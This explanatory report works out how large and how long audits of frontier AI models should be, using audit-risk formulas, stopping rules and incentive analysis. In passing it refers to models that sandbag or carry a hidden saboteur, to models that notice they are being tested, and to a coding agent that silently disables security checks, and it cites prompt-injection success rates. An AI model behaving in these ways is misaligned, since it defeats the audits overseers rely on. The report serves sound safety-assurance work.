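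Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an alignment assessment that included thousands of transcripts from automated audits, reviews of training data, and case studies of particular behaviours. AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs contributed outside tests. Anthropic also tested several snapshots of the model taken during training. For dangerous capabilities, it used the highest score from any snapshot, which is a cautious approach when the model changes during testing. For other evaluations, it reports results from the final version unless it states otherwise, so an empty search on that version applies to the model customers use.

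Outside groups fill some of the gaps with fixed-budget tests. Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026, summarised in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of its tests covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing. Attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, 94.3% of the time.

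Both results depend on the limit of 15 attacks. If every target had the same hit rate, Argon's 2.3% would rise to about 27% within 200 attacks, but the increase would probably be smaller because hit rates vary across targets. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a short test could make them look stronger than they are.

### What the rules require

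Law, voluntary codes or developers' own commitments could set the strictest obligations on effort. To settle how long a search should run, a rule would have to specify a minimum amount of testing, a detectable rate or a condition for stopping.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks signatories to give evaluators adequate time, model access, computing power and staff, all of which affect what a search can find. Access can matter more than time. In the sandbagging audit, permission to train the models exposed a saboteur that 160 hours of other work had missed. But "adequate" is definite only once someone specifies how rare a flaw the search should be able to catch. Setting a minimum number of weeks wouldn't settle this, since four weeks can be far more than enough for one model and far too little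 for another.

State laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety reports. In Illinois, SB 315 will require third-party auditors to evaluate developers' safety practices. Evaluating practices is different from searching a model for flaws, because an auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test in its plan without learning whether those tests would have caught a flaw. To find that out, the auditor would need to know the tests' measured sensitivity, or have the time and access to measure it.

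GAO's report led Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it, to promise an early hearing and possible mandatory testing before release. GAO's 12-hour test would work well for detecting weak safeguards, because any success in breaking them is conclusive. It would be much less useful for certifying strong ones, because a model with an average time to failure of 100 hours would pass 89% of the time.

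Developers' own frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do. Reaching one triggers stronger protections, as happened when Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes something close to a stopping rule. The company sets scores on certain tests in advance and treats a model that stays below them as lacking the dangerous capability in question.

That rule no longer worked for Opus 4.6, which had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic still concluded that the model lacked the ability, relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully do the job. Those judgments may well have been right, but they were made after testing and replaced a limit chosen beforehand. Anthropic says that confidently ruling out such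 thresholds is becoming "increasingly difficult".

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is more specific about attacks. A model meets the standard if none of the known or readily discoverable jailbreaks that the standard covers can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI's test for the standard also has a detectable rate, although FAR.AI doesn't present it that way. If universal jailbreaks make up 0.3% of the attack space, the test has about a 95% chance of finding at least one with 1,000 random attacks, ignoring errors by the judge.

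FAR.AI proposes that governments use the standard when buying AI systems or when deciding which models most need their limited testing budgets. The second use suits the evidence better. The test is cheap, and it found weaknesses in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within a few thousand dollars' worth of random attacks. A pass shows only that a model needs a harder search, and FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

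## How should the audit budget for a frontier model be set?

No law or code yet sets how rare a flaw an audit must be able to catch, so whoever pays for or requires the audit has to choose. Financial auditors face a similar choice. They can't read every invoice, and there may be no serious error to find, so their profession has a standard way to decide how much checking is enough.

### The audit risk model

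The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US public companies. In the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, audit risk is the chance that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud big enough to matter. It has three components:

- inherent risk, the chance that a misstatement arises, ignoring the company's controls
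- control risk, the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it
- detection risk, the chance that the auditor's own procedures miss it

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives the relationship as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

That standard also splits detection risk between broad checks on the figures and detailed tests of a sample. Suppose an auditor accepts a 5% audit risk and sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case. If the company's controls would catch half of all misstatements, and the broad checks would miss 30% of the rest, the detailed tests can have at most a 33% chance of missing what remains. If the auditor can rely on neither the controls nor the broad checks, that chance can be at most 5%.

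For an AI model, inherent risk is the chance that training produces the flaw, and control risk is the chance that the developer's own testing and repairs fail to remove it. Their product is the prior. If training produces the flaw in 20% of models like this one and the developer removes it half the time, the prior is 10%. Detection risk is the miss probability, β. Audit risk is the prior times β, so with a β of 5% it is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

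That 0.5% is the chance, before the audit, that the flaw exists and the audit will miss it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is slightly higher, at 0.55%. The gap is much larger when the prior is high. For a universal jailbreak with a 99% prior, the same β gives an audit risk of just under 5%, but an empty search would leave an 83% chance that the jailbreak exists. The product of the prior and β is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk remaining after an empty search for hidden behaviours, but a poor one for jailbreaks.

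The model also assumes that the auditor's methods are sound. The PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, which a bigger sample reduces, from nonsampling risk, which it doesn't. An auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's books will never discover debts that the company left out. The formula treats nonsampling risk as negligible, on the grounds that good planning and supervision can make it so. AI auditors can't yet make that assumption, because they miss too many planted behaviours.

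The auditor's tests may also miss the same flaws as the developer's, so an auditor using similar methods should expect a lower hit rate on the remaining flaws than the developer had on the ones it caught.

### From a harm to a number of trials

The calculation below keeps the running example's 10% prior but looks for a much rarer flaw.

1. Name the target and its harm. Here the target is a coding agent that switches off a security check without telling the user, and each incident costs a customer $60,000 on average. "Misalignment" would be too vague a target, because no judge could score it consistently.
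2. Choose the detectable rate, the smallest hit rate the audit is designed to catch. The agent will carry out a million relevant tasks before its next audit, and the sponsor wants to catch any flaw that would cause 100 incidents or more. That makes the rate one in 10,000.
3. Choose the miss probability by dividing the acceptable audit risk by the prior. If the sponsor accepts 0.5%, β is 0.5% / 10%, or 5%.
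4. Find the number of trials that an ideal search would need. By the zero-hit bound, it is 29,956.
5. Correct for hits that go unrecorded. If the agent misbehaves in tests only 80% as often as in real use, and the judge recognises 75% of the cases, the search records 60% of the hits it should. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 49,900 trials.
6. Correct for near-duplicate trials. If each trial is worth only a quarter of an independent one, the total rises to about 200,000.
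7. Multiply by the price. At $0.50 per trial, including the judge and human checks, the search costs about $100,000.

In symbols, where d is the detectable rate, s the share of hits recorded and c the correction for near-duplicates, the number of trials is approximately

ln(1/β) × c / (d × s)

For a jailbreak, the detectable rate should be based on the number of attempts an attacker could make rather than the volume of ordinary use. Suppose an attacker could make 1,000 attempts before the operator noticed, and the sponsor will accept a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. The detectable rate is then 1 − 0.9^(1/1,000), or about one in 9,500, close to the figure in the example.

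The correction factor for near-duplicates is the hardest number to justify. In the model that Salako and Zhao use for dependent tests, a factor of 4 means a hit has a 75% chance of being followed immediately by another. The team has to estimate this factor from planted flaws or known flaws in similar models.

Dividing by 0.6 works only if unrecorded hits are scattered at random. If the procedure can never expose a share u of flaws, because the model detects every test or the prompts never cover the relevant subject, the overall miss probability is u + (1 − u) × β. With u at 10% and β at 5%, that is 14.5%, which makes the audit risk almost three times what the sponsor accepted. Once u exceeds 5%, no number of trials can bring the miss probability down to 5%. The team should therefore estimate u with planted flaws before it buys 200,000 trials.

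The sponsor should reserve the whole $100,000, because stopping at the first hit would lower the expected cost only to about $93,000. This budget covers a search for only one flaw. Twenty separate searches would cost $2 million, but a team could save most of that by scoring the same trials for several flaws at once.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as in the example.

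| Input | In the example | Easier case | Budget | Harder case | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Price per trial | $0.50 | $0.10 | $20,000 | $5 | $1,000,000 |
| Correction for near-duplicates | 4 | 1 | $25,000 | 10 | $250,000 |
| Share of hits recorded | 60% | 90% | $67,000 | 30% | $200,000 |
| Prior, with audit risk kept at 0.5% | 10% | 1% | $23,000 | 50% | $154,000 |
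| Miss probability, with the prior kept at 10% | 5% | 10% | $77,000 | 1% | $154,000 |

The detectable rate and the price of each test matter most, because the budget is proportional to the price and inversely proportional to the detectable rate. If the flaw appears only in long agent runs, a sponsor can't do much about the price, so most of the discussion should be about the detectable rate. People know least about the prior probability of a flaw, but raising it from 10% to 50% increases the budget by only about half.

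Improving the trials can cost less than running more of them. Writing prompts varied enough to cut the correction for near-duplicates from 4 to 2 would save $50,000. Improving the search so that it records 80% of hits instead of 60% would save $25,000.

### When to stop early or go on

Stopping halfway would raise the miss probability from 5% to 22%, so an empty first half isn't a good enough reason to stop.

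A better reason to pause or stop an audit is that the search isn't working. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds in advance that trigger a review, a pause or a halt. These thresholds prevent researchers from stopping too soon and from collecting more data despite a known problem. The paper's guidance is for experiments with human participants, but the same reasoning applies to audits. During the search, an audit team could give its judge a few hundred transcripts known to contain the target behavior and pause if the judge misses more than half of them. The team could also pause if the model mentions being tested in more than a fifth of the transcripts.

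The conditions for extending the search should be just as definite. If the search records 45% of hits instead of 60%, the formula raises the cap from 200,000 trials to about 266,000. The team could also reserve a fixed number of trials for following up near misses. Stopping earlier than planned is more dangerous than running extra trials, which produce more false alarms to check but can't make the search more likely to miss a flaw.

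### What to report

A reader should be able to redo the calculation, which requires the exact model version, the number of trials, the detectable rate, the miss probability, both corrections with the evidence for them, and any departures from the plan. Kaur asks evaluators to publish such figures for each category of harm, and to state the claim the figures support instead of the raw observation.

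For the worked example, the claim might read, "This search had a 95% chance of catching the behaviour if it occurs in at least one in 10,000 tasks like those we tested, assuming that we recorded 60% of hits and that four trials gave as much evidence as one independent trial."

Most audit conclusions are much vaguer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent proposal for auditing AI companies, gives an example conclusion for a three-week audit: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The conclusion includes the time and the type of access, but not how common a failure the auditors could have missed.

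### A fixed minimum for every model

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels and recommend the lowest as a minimum for all frontier AI. They describe that level as an audit of one system, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, with limited red-teaming and some non-public information. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

A floor is practical because nobody has to agree on a prior, a developer can't argue its way down to no testing, and an outsider can easily check whether the audit took place. But it might not buy much. The whole fee would pay for three to six searches like the one in the example, with nothing left for interviews or documents.

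Brundage and colleagues see other drawbacks. Requiring more audits than auditors have the capacity to do could encourage them to produce poor ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Small companies might also abandon products they can't afford to have audited.

### Effort scaled to capability or harm

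The same proposal sets a higher near-term goal, its second level, for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors spend months examining the model, use its internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and red-team far more extensively, for $1 million or more. Two further levels would involve continuous oversight costing several million dollars a year, but aren't yet feasible. The argument for a sliding scale is that extra assurance is worth more for systems in which a missed flaw would do more damage.

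This approach requires ranking models before auditing them. Brundage and colleagues point out that the computing power used in initial training, an early way of deciding which models to regulate, has become a worse guide as developers use more computing power for later training and for running the model. A ranking by general ability can also overlook a specialised model that is dangerous in one field.

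If damage builds up incident by incident, greater harm per incident should lower the detectable rate. This costs much more than lowering the miss probability. Suppose each incident in the example would do ten times as much damage. Cutting the miss probability from 5% to 0.5% would raise the budget to about $177,000. But a flaw that appears once in 100,000 tasks would now do as much total damage as the original target, and an audit on this budget would still miss it about 59% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time would cost $1 million.

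### Effort matched to the likely attacker

Developers defend against particular people, so it seems natural to match the auditor's skills, tools and time to the likely attacker's. Brundage and colleagues want testers to subject safeguards to strong adversarial pressure, and complain that outside evaluators have rarely checked whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat.

It makes sense for the auditor to be as skilled as the attacker, but the auditor needs to make far more attempts. If the auditor makes only as many attempts as the attacker would and finds nothing, that rules out only flaws that would give the attacker more than a 95% chance of success, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a 50% chance takes about 4.3 times the attacker's number of attempts, and ruling out a 10% chance takes about 28 times. The auditor also has to allow for many attackers, since a hundred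 people making 1,000 attempts each will probably find something that one of them would miss.

This principle has no answer for hidden behaviours that appear in ordinary use, because there may be no attacker to match.

### Value of information

An economist would keep searching as long as the next trial is worth more than it costs. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) cites two such rules from software engineering, Chávez's decision-analytic stopping rule for commercial software and Prowell's cost-benefit criterion for statistical testing.

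In the example, a flaw at the detectable rate would cause 100 incidents costing $60,000 each, so finding it saves about $6 million before repair costs. Search theory's give-up threshold requires a find to be worth about $333,000 to justify the first trial and about $6 million to justify the 200,000th, so the $100,000 budget happens to be about right.

The calculation also gives a reason not to keep searching for rarer flaws. A flaw that appears a tenth as often causes a tenth of the damage, and each trial is a tenth as likely to expose it, so a trial aimed at it is worth a hundredth as much. This argument fails for catastrophes, because a single incident may do all the damage.

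Nobody knows what a catastrophe would cost, so a precise-looking answer rests on a guess, though setting a fixed miss probability requires one too. The calculation is most useful as a check. For example, it should show a sponsor who thinks a flaw would do $500 million of damage that a $100,000 search is too short.

### Searching after release

An agent performs far more tasks after release than any audit can test. If reviewers read a random 5% of the agent's million tasks and recognise 60% of the incidents they read, they have a 95% chance of catching a flaw with a hit rate of one in 10,000. They would read 50,000 real tasks, whereas the audit needs 200,000 test trials because test trials are more repetitive. This calculation assumes that the real tasks are fully independent.

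The drawback of monitoring is that customers suffer the incidents. For each one the reviewers caught, about 33 would happen, at a cost of $2 million. Monitoring therefore suits frequent, minor failures that the developer can correct quickly. It is a poor substitute for an audit when one incident would be a disaster, or when the developer publishes the model's weights and can't recall them.

A bounty pays outsiders who report a flaw, so the sponsor pays nothing if there is none to find. But outsiders bear the cost of failed trials, and they too may give up. If each trial costs them $0.50, their chance of success matches the audit team's, and the prior probability of a flaw is 10%, a reward below $333,000 wouldn't justify even the first trial. People with better ideas might still try. If nobody claims the reward, the sponsor usually doesn't know how many trials took place, so the lack of claims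 is weak evidence that there is no flaw. Some researchers also stay away because they fear that a developer will suspend their accounts or sue them, which is why Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for good-faith testing.

Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring as well as audits, because models and the software around them change constantly. Under their plan, each audit conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse when one of them changed materially.

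A sponsor can combine these principles by first setting a minimum budget, so that some search always happens. The sponsor can then use the potential harm and the likely attacker to choose how rare a flaw the audit should be able to detect, and check the resulting budget against the value of finding a flaw. Monitoring can cover flaws that are too rare to catch before release but tolerable until someone notices them.

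### Who gains when the search stops?

A developer that wants to launch benefits from stopping the search before it finds anything. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage from the flaw in the example, and customers would bear the rest. Finding the flaw is then worth $600,000 to the developer instead of $6 million, so even a developer that hides nothing would calculate that it should stop after about 42,000 trials. A search of that length would miss 53% of flawed models.

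An auditor paid per finding has an incentive to keep searching and to count doubtful hits. If the judge wrongly flags one reply in 1,000, a search of 200,000 trials on a model with nothing to find produces about 200 false alarms to argue over. A daily rate also encourages a longer search, while a fixed fee encourages the auditor to finish quickly, perhaps by padding the trial count with near-duplicates.

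Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the audit's result, but they don't think this is enough. An auditor who hopes for more work, or for access to the next model, still has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. They also want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company, and audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions consider it a risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, though that threshold may be unrealistic in an industry with so few potential clients.

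Money for audits could come from insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry instead of from the developer. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best, so it is too early to recommend one. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate results, but their losses end at the policy limit, so they have less reason to pay for a search for catastrophes.

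Whoever pays, the developer shouldn't control the budget once the search begins. The sponsor could deposit the full $100,000 with an independent body and send any unspent money to other audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor would then gain financially from stopping early, although the developer would still save time.

### Registering the rule in advance

Kaur proposes that evaluators register the harm categories, detectable rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before anyone decides whether to deploy the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, similarly calls for a public commitment to a plan, including which departures from it are acceptable, after the test is built and before it runs.

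*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), for example, committed its full protocol before paying for any runs. The protocol planned one run for each of 15 combinations of method and software, and prohibited rerunning a valid result in the hope of a better one. One combination repeatedly failed to produce a valid result. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers logged a rule that if it failed too, they would stop and count the result as missing data. The fifth attempt failed, and they applied the rule.

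Registration also has to cover searches that never reach the final report. If a single audit has a 5% chance of giving a flawed model a clean result, a developer that commissions five independent audits and chooses which one to publish has a 23% chance of getting at least one clean result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many versions of a prompt they tried, because cheap experiments make it easy to try many options without anyone else knowing.

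The same template requires a rule for refused, filtered or malformed replies. This rule can change the conclusion of an audit. If a fifth of the 200,000 trials crashed and the team counted them as clean, the true miss probability would be about 9% instead of 5%.

Registration needn't stop red-teamers from following up unexpected clues, because a team can register the target, the standard for a hit, the cap and the stopping rule while leaving the choice of attacks open. Brundage and colleagues support registration but also consider loosely structured red-teaming essential for discovering new kinds of failure. If publishing the plan would help the developer prepare for the test, the auditor can deposit it with an independent body and release it after the test.

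### After a hit

When a search finds a flaw, a person should confirm it, the developer should repair it, and the count should restart at zero on the repaired model. The developer's regression tests don't count towards the new total. The auditor should keep some related prompts secret so that the developer can't train the repair on them.

Restarting with the same budget sounds strict, since it gives no credit for earlier clean trials. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that it can be too lenient. They studied a nuclear reactor's protection system, which the operator wanted to show failed on no more than one demand in 1,000, with 99% confidence. Starting from the assumption that every failure rate was equally likely, the system had to handle 4,602 simulated demands without failing. If it failed,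 engineers would repair it and test it again. Littlewood and Wright calculated how long the next test should be:

| Demand on which the first failure occurs | Further failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

An early failure is evidence of a poor system. A standard restart discards that evidence, so with enough restarts even a bad system will eventually pass.

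In this table, a late failure shortens the next test. Littlewood and Wright thought this undesirable for a safety-critical system and preferred to set a target for future performance, such as a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure. The first test is still 4,602 demands long, but each failure makes the next test at least 25 demands longer.

Littlewood and Wright's calculations assume that the repair leaves reliability unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair works, but optimistic if it introduces a worse fault, which they left out because they had no good way to model it. The choice of prior matters even more. Salako and Muhammad repeated the calculation for the 46-demand target, keeping only a few features of Littlewood and Wright's prior and assuming the worst about the rest. The required length of the first test grew from 4,602 demands to between about 39,000 and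 47,000. If the assessor's stated beliefs are too coarse to separate acceptable failure rates from unacceptable ones, no amount of failure-free testing is enough after a single failure.

The audit risk model gives a simpler way to adjust the budget. When a sample contains more errors than expected, the PCAOB tells auditors to revise their risk assessments and consider changing their other tests. An AI auditor can likewise raise the prior. If a hit in the worked example raises the estimated chance of another such flaw from 10% to 30%, the miss probability has to fall to 1.7% to keep the audit risk at 0.5%. The new search then costs about $136,000. The method behind the reactor table gives about $141,000 if the first hit came after the equivalent of 5,000 ideal trials.

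Updates cause a similar problem even when nobody has found a flaw. If the developer changes the model every week and each change restarts the count, the search in the example would cost about $5 million a year. The developer and auditor therefore need to agree beforehand on which changes are large enough to require a new search. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this yet.
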